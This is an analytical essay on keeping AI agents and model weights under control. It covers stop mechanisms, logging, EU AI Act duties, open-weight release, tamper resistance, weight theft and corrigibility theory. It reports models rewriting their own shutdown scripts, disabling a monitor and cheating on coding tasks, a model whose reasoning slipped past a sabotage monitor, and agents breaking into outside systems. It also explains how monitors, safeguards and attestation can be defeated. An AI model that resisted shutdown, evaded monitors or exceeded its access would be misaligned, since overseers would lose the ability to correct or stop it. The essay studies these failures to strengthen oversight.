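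Cancelling one credential doesn't stop an agent, which may hold other credentials. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that run autonomously had none. On some business platforms, the only documented option is to stop every agent at once.

### Keeping logs

A log lets people reconstruct what an agent did, provided the agent can't alter it and someone reads it. Staufer and colleagues found that ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed record of the agent's actions. Twelve either didn't monitor usage or only notified users when they reached their limit. The researchers did not test the products, so some may have better records than their makers describe.

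Long logs are hard to search. Anthropic missed one set of test records in its July review and found a fourth incident in them in August, seven months after it happened. One of its newer monitors, which checks a model's written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Investigators should therefore give more weight to the record of an agent's actions than to the agent's explanation of them.

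### Telling deployers that a model is stronger than documented

A deployer chooses permissions to suit the abilities it thinks the model has. If testers later find that the model can do more, those permissions may be too generous, but the deployer has no reason to change them until someone tells it about the finding. The developer would need to know which deployers use the model, tell them which abilities it assumed when it documented the model, and say which permissions to reconsider. For a serious finding, the developer could restrict risky tools by default until each deployer had responded.

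No developer seems to have promised this kind of notice. The EU's AI Act comes closest, by requiring developers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation up to date for companies that build systems on them. A notice sent to those companies may never reach the businesses that use their products. Nine of the 30 agents let customers choose between models from different developers, and other products switch models automatically. A stronger model can therefore inherit permissions set for a weaker one. A change of model should prompt the same review as a warning.

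### What EU law asks of deployers and modifiers

The AI Act divides duties among the developer of a model, the *provider* of a system built on it, and the deployer. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of its substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. These are safety components of certain regulated products, or systems intended for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

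Once it applies, Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it will have to suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

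Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the heavier duties of a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. Under separate European Commission guidelines, anyone who retrains a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the retraining uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Their duties then cover only the change.

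The shop in the example would probably have none of these obligations, because maintaining a shop's website is not a high-risk use and handing over a password takes no training computation. A deployer can greatly increase what an agent can do without doing anything that these rules count as a modification. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a system whose risks stay fairly stable after deployment and whose makers and users have clearly separate roles. Agents fit neither assumption well. The researchers call the unclear division of roles the "many hands" problem, and they doubt that making providers disclose more will solve it.

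### The case for leaving control with deployers

Deployers have good reasons to resist closer supervision by developers. A hospital may not want an AI company to read the logs of an agent that handles patient records. Deployers also know things developers can't, such as which database is live and which deletions are part of the nightly routine. A business that depends on one vendor's controls can lose service when the vendor changes its rules. It can also lose service when a government intervenes, as Fable 5's customers did in June.

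Anthropic argues that it is too early to mandate particular forms of supervision, and that requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the experiment on approval fatigue supports it. Anthropic would judge oversight by whether people can see what an agent is doing and intervene effectively.

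Some of these conflicts have practical solutions. A deployer can keep detailed logs on its own machines and hand over the relevant part after an incident. It can also use its local knowledge in a classifier it runs itself, and let an auditor test that classifier.

The argument for the deployer's control is strongest where the deployer would bear the loss. The shop should be free to let an agent delete its test data unsupervised. But the organisations that Claude and Gemini broke into had not chosen the model, the network settings or the approval rules, and some of them did not know that anything had happened. Ordinary deployers should therefore not control the limits on attacking other people's systems. The exceptions should be security testers whom the developer has vetted and whose test environments someone has checked.

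## Open release, theft, and limits built into the weights or the hardware

Limits that a developer enforces on its own servers do not apply to people who run the weights elsewhere. Those people can also retrain the model, merge it with another, shrink it to fit cheaper hardware, and share the result. If the developer later discovers an unexpected capability, it can warn them but cannot correct their copies.

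### Why nobody can recall published weights

A complete recall needs every holder to cooperate. Suppose *n* people hold copies, and each independently deletes theirs on request with probability *p*. Then

chance of a complete recall = p^n

If each holder complies with probability *p* = 0.99, all of 100 holders will comply about 37 percent of the time, and all of 1,000 about 0.004 percent of the time. For an even chance that all 1,000 comply, *p* would have to be 0.9993. Real holders don't all decide independently, since an employer can order its whole staff to delete a file. But the people who want the model for an attack are the least likely to delete it, and the model can spread again from one surviving copy.

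After the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that the model was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate widely.

Newer models spread quickly too. The download page for *GLM-5.3*, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, shows 410,074 downloads in a month. Some users download the same files repeatedly, so nobody knows how many people hold a copy. The page also links to 37 *quantized* versions, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A hosting site can find exact duplicates of a file by its digital fingerprint, but quantizing changes the fingerprint, so a search for the original will miss all of these versions.

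### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index. That leaves closed developers much less time to discover a dangerous ability before anyone can download it than a gap of years would.

The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the cyber abilities of open-weight and closed models. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated network attacks, it matched a model from almost seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that the newer result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight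 models* later estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity, based on GLM-5.3.

Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also put GLM-5.2 four months behind on cyber tasks, but found its overall ability similar to that of a model released six months earlier. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often use outside hosting companies that may not run open models well.

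Epoch's four-month figure also measures how long ago a closed model first reached the score that an open one has now. The relevant figure for a hold is how long open models will take to reach today's best closed model. The two periods would be equal if progress were steady, but Epoch puts the current gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, open models would need about seven months to gain 8 points.

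### What the lag does to a hold

Suppose a closed developer's new model is *L* days ahead of the best open-weight model, and the developer delays its release by *W* days. Open developers keep working during the delay at a relative speed *r*, where 1 means that nothing slows them down. The time between the closed model's release and the first open model to match it is

lead left after release = L − (r × W)

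| Length of hold | Four-month lead, open developers not slowed | Four-month lead, open developers at half speed | Seven-month lead, open developers not slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 108 days | 115 days | 199 days |
| 42 days | 80 days | 101 days | 171 days |
| 90 days | 32 days | 77 days | 123 days |

If a developer is four months ahead of open developers and holds a model for 90 days, about one month of its lead remains. This assumes that the lead would otherwise stay constant, that open developers publish as soon as they catch up, and that nobody steals the held model.

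It also assumes that open developers work at full speed, which is doubtful. Some may rely on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and they can't do this with a model that only its developer can use. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites insiders who say that measures against distillation and new US chip rules are already slowing Chinese developers. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but it may now come out in 2027. If Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, loses all access to computing power abroad, it could need 12 months or more between its leading models instead of six.

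The Chinese government could also slow open releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in a July speech, and that China has not decided how to balance them.

The hold can be useful even when the remaining lead is short. The open model arrives on the same day whether or not the closed developer waits. Software maintainers who get early access during the hold can use the full four months to fix flaws. But everyone else loses three of those months and gets the new tool only about a month before attackers can download an unrestricted equivalent.

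### Testing what an attacker could turn the model into

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to find dangerous abilities before release, including abilities that other people could add. OpenAI tried to do this with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called *malicious fine-tuning*. The researchers trained gpt-oss, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

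The retrained models still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High level in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the larger model had not reached High either. OpenAI also asked whether the release would give people biological capabilities they couldn't already get from other open models. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well.

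Malicious fine-tuning is a far more informative test than counting refused requests, because anyone with the weights can train refusals away. But OpenAI could try only the techniques it had in 2025, and the weights will still be available when people invent better ones. OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b, was also a fairly easy case, because OpenAI could compare it with o3, a stronger model whose risks it had already assessed (on Epoch's index, gpt-oss-120b scores about 141 and o3 about 147). Nobody has such a reference point for a model at the frontier.

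Comparing each new model with other open models can miss a gradual rise in capability. If each new open model is 5 percent more capable than the last, no single release adds much, but ten of them add 63 percent. The comparison makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already public.

### What open developers did in 2026

Few open developers have published tests like OpenAI's. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites an October 2026 count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Only 3.6 percent, or about 31 models, had published safety results. Others may have been tested privately. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation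 by the non-profit SaferAI. British and American government testers also found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with cyberattacks without resistance, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

In August, Z.ai wrote on the download page for GLM-5.3 that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" as it expanded *post-training*, the stage after pretraining. GLM-5.3 has the same pretrained base as GLM-5.2, but it scored 54 percent on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, up from GLM-5.2's 24 percent. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* says Z.ai did not train the model as a dedicated cybersecurity model. But Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had it practise finding vulnerabilities. Both can be true if cyber tasks were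 one part of a broader programme. Z.ai could then have expected some improvement and been surprised only by its size.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. It acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model after release. Well after those two weeks, outsiders were still learning what the model could do. On 29 October, eleven weeks after Z.ai's warning, Epoch AI reported that the model had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per release. A developer that had kept its weights private could then have blocked such requests, but Z.ai can block them only on its own service.

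DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published a policy on 3 December that treats hosting a model and publishing its weights as separate decisions. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

| Level | How the model compares with others in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
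|---|---|---|
| **L1** | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| **L2** | Equal to or stronger than the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | Analysis of "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, tests without guardrails, and approval by an ethics committee |
| **L3** | Equal to or stronger than the leading closed models | Approval by the committee, and an analysis that documents a safety margin below the red lines |

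Testing without guardrails is the most useful part of the policy because people who download the model do not get the guardrails on DeepSeek's servers. In a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of runs without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent with them. DeepSeek also keeps its evaluators organisationally separate from the teams that manage releases.

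The levels are relative, however. If a careless rival publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model that was at L2 falls to L1 and needs less scrutiny, although it is as dangerous as before. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. It has also not yet had to apply the policy to a hard case. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that DeepSeek has not announced that it will block downloads of any particular model.

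### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Any lasting protection for a downloaded copy has to be in the weights or in the hardware that runs them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether a developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by removing it from the training text. The researchers used a list of key terms to find documents that might help someone create a biological threat, ran a classifier on those documents, and removed the ones it flagged. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch and attacked them by fine-tuning them on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats.

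The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and filtering added less than 1 percent to the training computation.

The attack took little computation. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so 300 million tokens and 6.9 billion weights require about 1.2 × 10^19 operations. One Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, could do that in about nine hours at 40 percent of its top speed. Collecting the text, which would fill about 3,000 books, is harder. The method therefore protects best against someone who lacks expert material and hopes to get it from the model.

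The researchers found that filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or connected a search tool, so filtering fails against someone who already has the information. A developer can also remove only what it knows to look for, which is a serious limitation if the capability is unexpected. Filtering the pretraining text would probably not have prevented GLM-5.3's cyber gains, because they came from later training on an unchanged base. Hacking also draws on ordinary programming skill, which no developer wants to remove from a coding model. If the developer discovers the danger after pretraining, it has to filter the data and pay for the whole training run again.

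### Training safeguards to survive tampering

Developers can instead try to make a finished model's safeguards harder to remove. Ordinary refusals offer very little *tamper resistance*. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times, without changing the weights.

Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, rehearsed the attack during training:

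1. They simulated an attacker who fine-tunes the model to recover a dangerous ability.
2. They measured how much of the ability returned.
3. They adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would recover less.
4. They also trained the model on harmless material to keep it useful, and repeated the cycle with different attacks.

The resulting safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. Simulating attacks during training adds a lot of computation. If each update requires 50 attack steps, it takes roughly 50 times as much compute as an ordinary update, although the developer needs to simulate attacks only in a short final stage.

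*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) retested this method and a similar one, and found that small changes to the attack could defeat both. The attacker has a large advantage because the developer must choose a defence before release, and the attacker can then study it and try as many methods as they like. Attackers can also avoid fine-tuning by merging a safe model with an unsafe one, which can pass on the unsafe behaviour, according to research cited in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

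A developer that claims its model is tamper-resistant should say which attacks it tried and how much data and computation each used. Tamper resistance may stop a casual user who follows a published method, but nobody has shown that it can stop a skilled team with months to work.

### Sealed hardware and keys that expire

Some customers want a model on their own premises, perhaps because they handle medical records. The developer can give them encrypted weights that only a sealed part of a chip can decrypt. The chip proves what software it is running through *remote attestation*:

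1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it.
3. The developer's server checks the signature and confirms that the software is an approved version with its safeguards in place.
4. The server sends a decryption key to the chip's protected memory.
5. The key expires after a set period, and the machine has to repeat the check to get another.

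If a model runs only with a key that expires, the developer keeps some of the control it has over a hosted model. If the developer discovers an unexpected capability, it can refuse to issue new keys until the customer installs a corrected version. With a 30-day key, a withdrawn copy could run for up to 30 more days, and for 15 on average. A one-day key would reduce the average to half a day, but a day-long failure of the key server would then stop every customer's copy, including those that hospitals depend on.

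Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* that the protected mode on Nvidia's chips slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7 percent, and large models hardly at all.

Sealed hardware is much weaker against someone who can open the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD processors and used them to defeat the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips as well. A hospital is unlikely to attempt this, but an intelligence service that has bought or seized a machine could.

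The scheme also can't protect an open-weight model, because the developer has no key to withhold if anyone can download readable weights. Under the scheme, customers who run a model locally so that nobody can switch it off would lose that benefit.

### Limits built into the chips

Chips can also restrict their users, whatever model they run. The RAND report *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024) discusses two designs. With *offline licensing*, a chip works only while it has a valid licence, which the issuer can refuse to renew. With a *fixed set*, each chip can exchange data at high speed with only a small group of other chips, which would keep people from combining thousands of chips into a training cluster. Both designs are proposals, so there are no results from large-scale use.

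Such limits restrict training much more than use. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up 753 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so ten can hold the model, and fewer can hold a more compressed version. A fixed set of chips large enough for ordinary business use would therefore also be large enough to run a stolen or downloaded model.

Current US rules work through export licences instead of the chip's design, but they have the same gap. According to KIberblick, a new rule requires a licence to supply US chips to a foreign data centre if the centre offers companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 H100s. That is 75 times as many as it takes to hold GLM-5.3. The rule may delay those companies' next frontier model, but it will do little to stop someone running an existing one.

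Chips already in use have no built-in licences or fixed sets, so the limits would take effect only as owners replaced their hardware. A licence that counts computation would also apply equally to medical research and to an attack. If it expired often enough to stop a dangerous model quickly, it would let the issuer shut down any business that used the chips.

### How hard it is to steal weights

A developer that doesn't release its weights can still lose control of them through theft. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) identifies 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into a supplier, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop.

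| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | An amateur | Several days and up to $1,000 |
| **2** | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | Several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| **3** | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months and up to $1 million |
| **4** | A leading state cyber agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
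| **5** | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) say in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that developers should be able to stop very well-resourced attackers by the time AI agents can rapidly improve themselves to catastrophic levels. They judged that this would take years and require measures far beyond those leading companies had in place.

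Anthropic made more modest claims when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said it had more than 100 security controls and could protect its weights against most attackers, but not the most sophisticated states or insiders. That is roughly the third of RAND's security levels. Anthropic has tightened its security since then, including during its delay in training, but the public has to rely mainly on the company's own account of its progress.

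One of the controls that Anthropic described in 2025 limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. A model the size of GLM-5.3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes at two bytes per weight. A thief could copy it in about four hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need more than 17 days at one megabyte a second, which gives security staff much more time to notice. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size first would cut the 17 days to about four. The control does nothing against an insider who carries out a storage drive.

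Theft can undo the benefit of a hold, because the developer immediately loses its four-month lead over the thief and may not know it. The lack of publicly confirmed thefts up to December 2025 is only weak evidence that none occurred, because a successful spy would leave few traces and a victim might keep quiet. A state that steals a model has good reason to keep it secret from rivals, so a stolen copy may spread less than an open release. But such a state is also among the actors best equipped to make the model more dangerous.

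### The case for publishing weights

Publishing weights lets outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission, as METR did with the DeepSeek and Qwen models. AISI says that some safety research requires access to the weights. Outsiders may well find an ability that the developer missed, as Epoch's researchers did when they tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox. But if the weights are already public, the developer can no longer recall the model. Researchers could examine the weights in a secure facility before release, preferably with someone other than the developer choosing them.

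Open release can also help defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on leading US models blocked its requests. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls that overstated. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

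The Hugging Face case is good evidence that defenders need a capable model that will not refuse them in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for publishing frontier weights, because a model several months behind the frontier was good enough. Closed developers could meet part of this need by approving defenders in advance.

The argument about power is harder to answer. If a few companies host all the best models, they and their governments decide who may use them, as Fable 5's customers found in June. Nobody can withdraw an open model from the people who already have it. This protects users from losing access, but it also makes a dangerous release permanent, and any reliable way to recall models would remove the protection.

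Open weights let universities, companies and smaller countries run a strong model without depending on a foreign supplier. But they spread power unevenly, because most individuals cannot afford ten H100s. Clymer and colleagues accept that wider access might strengthen defence and reduce the concentration of power. They still favour caution once models can rapidly improve enough to cause extreme catastrophes, until society has shown that it can withstand attacks on that scale.

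For most models, I would accept the risks of open release if worst-case tests leave a wide safety margin. The case for release is much weaker when a model has just surprised its developer, because the surprise is evidence that the tests and forecasts behind the decision were unreliable.

### Using the lag to prepare

If open models will match today's closed ones within months, defenders have those months to get ready. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed systems can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to improve their basic security and use AI in their defences. These measures help whether the dangerous model arrives through open release, theft or a less careful competitor.

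The main objection is that repairs can take longer than the lag, as Project Glasswing's backlog of unfixed open-source flaws showed. Even a finished fix protects only the people who install it, and GLM-5.3 could use Firefox's fixes to build attacks before users had the fixes.

Preparation is harder still in biology, because a software update cannot protect people from a new pathogen. Developing vaccines, building stockpiles and improving ventilation can take years, so a lead of four to seven months would cover only the beginning of the work. Every developer of a model with a dangerous biological ability would have to keep the weights private until those defences existed, because publishing even one such model would make the ability publicly available.

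## Whether a system and its copies stay open to correction

When a copy runs on someone else's machine, overseers depend heavily on its corrigibility, its disposition to accept correction or shutdown. Corrigibility comes from training and is stored in the weights, so an exact copy starts with as much of it as the original had. Researchers have tried for more than a decade to define corrigibility precisely and to design systems that have it. Extending it to successors and sub-agents has been among the hardest parts of the problem.

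### Four conditions for a correctable system

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four conditions that a corrigible system has to meet:

1. It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault.
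4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it changes itself or creates new systems.

The fourth condition matters most for copies. Suppose a coding agent starts a helper program and an hour later obeys an order to stop. If the helper keeps running, the agent's work continues even though the overseers have stopped the agent. A corrigible system should therefore create new agents only if they are corrigible too.

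Most goals give a system a reason to break these conditions. The theory describes a system by its *utility function*, which assigns a number to every outcome, and assumes that the system takes the action with the highest expected number. Saying the system "prefers" something means only that the number is higher. A robot that scores points for fetching coffee scores none after someone switches it off, so disabling the switch raises its expected score, even if nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

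This argument rests on assumptions that a designer could try to violate. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines six of them, from the philosopher Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem about agents that can influence their own shutdown buttons. One is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button to get them. The theorem would not apply to an agent trained to avoid tampering even apart from its results.

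Soares and colleagues doubt that developers could keep an AI system open to correction by penalizing it for tampering, for deceiving people and for creating agents without off switches. The system would still gain from any way of avoiding correction that the penalty didn't cover, and a very capable system might find one.

### Why indifference to the button fails

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turned against people. The guard is little protection if the AI gains by seizing the detonator. Armstrong proposed removing that gain by making the AI indifferent.

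Soares and colleagues studied a version with two goals. Let *N* be an outcome's value under the system's normal goal, and *S* its value under a second goal that rewards a safe shutdown. A correction *f* makes the two cases equal:

value if nobody presses the button = N

value if somebody presses it = S + f

f = (expected N if nobody presses) − (expected S if somebody presses)

Each of the system's actions now has the same expected value whether or not somebody presses the button. The system will therefore give up no value to change the chance of a press, and it will shut down if somebody presses the button.

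The problem arises when the system builds something. Soares and colleagues imagine a construction project in which the system writes the software for the heavy machinery. Suppose making the machines obey a shutdown order takes 1 point of extra work, and machines that keep running after an order do 1,000 points of harm.

| Design | Value if nobody presses | S if somebody presses | Correction f | Corrected value if somebody presses |
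|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Machines obey the order** | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| **Machines ignore the order** | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The system chooses the machines that ignore the order, because 100 is more than 99 in both cases. The correction cancels the whole 1,000-point penalty, and it would also cancel a million-point penalty in full. Soares and colleagues prove that the same happens for any saving, however small, and any harm, however large, so the proposal fails the fourth condition completely.

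The correction can also give the system a reason to arrange its own shutdown. Suppose the system scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The system could build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, which scores 10, and the correction raises the score for a press to match. The system therefore values the arm at 10, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. In a more harmful case, a system might commit itself to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would switch it off.

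Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody knew how to keep a system and its successors correctable, or even what a solution should do. A system that must keep its successors correctable regardless of the effort required might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. If that effort is to have a limit, someone has to decide what the limit is.

### When a system does best by deferring

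*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. If the person switches it off, that is evidence that its plan was bad.

The robot can act at once and bypass the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the person either approves the action or switches the robot off.

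Take an action that has a 95 percent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 5 percent chance of being worth −20:

acting at once = 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5

A perfect reviewer would approve the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so deferring would be worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Now suppose the reviewer makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad:

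deferring = 0.95 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.05 × e × 20 = 9.5 − 10.5e

Deferring is the better choice if 9.5 − 10.5e is more than 8.5, which means an error rate below about 9.5 percent.

Of the 10.5 points in that formula, 9.5 come from good actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks. If the reviewer's only mistake were to approve bad actions, deferring would never be worse than acting alone. A reviewer who approves everything protects nobody, but the robot still has no reason to bypass that reviewer, so its willingness to wait for approval is weak evidence of good oversight.

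The result changes as the system becomes more capable. If the chance that the action is harmful is *q* instead of 5 percent, and the other numbers stay the same, deferring is better when *e* is below 2q / (1 + q).

| Chance that the action is harmful | Deferring wins if the reviewer's error rate is below |
|---|---|
| 20 percent | 33 percent |
| 5 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 1 percent | 2.0 percent |
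| 0.1 percent | 0.2 percent |

The fewer harmful proposals a system makes, the more accurate a reviewer must be to be worth consulting. Engels and colleagues' oversight games showed that reviewers' accuracy tends to fall as the gap in ability widens. A system far more capable than its reviewers could therefore satisfy every assumption of the game and still calculate that it would do better by ignoring the reviewers.

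Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference is sometimes wrong. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But the system decides whether to defer using its own estimates of how often it and the reviewer are wrong. A system that overrates itself will bypass people who could have caught its mistakes, and those people may be unable to tell it from a system that really is that reliable. They have good reason to want an off switch that works even when the system judges them too unreliable to use it.

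The paper's formula for imperfect people assumes that the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues dropped that assumption in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) and allowed any pattern of human error. They found that five statistics are enough to determine what the robot will do.

A deeper assumption is that the system is already trying to serve the person. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that building such a system is itself an unsolved problem. Uncertainty does not help much if the designers got the goal wrong. Soares and colleagues give the example of a system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction and left to learn what satisfies them. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

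The game also has only one robot and one off switch, so it offers no guarantee about copies or helpers.

### Extending the guarantee to sub-agents

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories (courses of events) of the same length. Such an agent can prefer one hour of good work to one hour of bad work, but it has no preference between one hour of work and two. Together with some further conditions, this makes the agent ignore how its actions change the chance of an early shutdown, so it will not give anything up to avoid one.

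*Towards shutdownable agents* provides some experimental support. It reports on a training method that rewards agents for choosing at random between the best trajectories of each length. In unfamiliar environments, the trained agents were significantly less likely to accept a loss to influence when they shut down. Hudson objects that the approach can reduce performance and that the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were certain. The condition alone also does not settle whether an agent that starts a copy and then stops has ended its trajectory.

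Hudson's own proposal changes the goal in three steps:

1. Give the system a free way to refuse any correction, so that it never gains by spending effort to prevent one.
2. Reward each action by what it would have achieved if the system had refused all corrections.
3. Add a small bonus for accepting them.

Suppose a robot can go straight to its target, past a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, or first make a detour to disable such requests. If the robot is allowed to refuse requests, the direct route is worth 10 and the detour 9. If the bonus is 0.1, going straight and accepting requests scores 10.1, more than any other option. The robot therefore takes the route it would have taken anyway, but stops if asked.

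Hudson covers sub-agents and successors by adding a penalty, larger than any possible gain, for creating an agent that is not correctable in the same way. The proof assumes that the designer already knows which actions would create such an agent. As a short-term substitute, Hudson suggests penalising the training of a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This would not cover starting another instance of existing weights, which involves no training, even though the instance's new instructions might make it harder to stop.

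None of Hudson's experiments involved agents that create other agents, but one tested language models. The models received coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, along with a warning that a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed an intention to cheat. When they also learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 percent of the time. When the prompt told them to pursue the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1 percent of the time. With that prompt they still cheated in about 92 percent of cases, so the change had made them easier to catch and stop without making them behave better.

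*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) deals with sub-agents most directly. The system has five separate scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. They are weighted so that success at the task cannot make up for a safety failure. The paper proves an upper limit on the chance that the system acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible over a series of steps. This limit extends to sub-agents only if each inherits the same five scores.

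For long tasks the theorem promises very little. Let γ be the weight that the system gives to each step relative to the one before, and *B* the highest score available in a single step. The proof requires every safety margin to be larger than 2Bγ / (1 − γ). One of the margins is no larger than *w*, the smallest of the four safety weights, while *B* includes all four and so exceeds 4w. The requirement therefore implies

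w > 8w × γ / (1 − γ)

This holds only if γ is below 1/9, which would make the system extremely short-sighted. The theorem also multiplies the system's errors by a factor that grows with the number of steps. At γ = 0.1, the factor is 11 after two steps and 11,111 after five. An agent that works for hours may take thousands of steps. Nayebi's list is still a useful statement of what a sub-agent should inherit, but it is not yet a guarantee for the kind of agents people now use.

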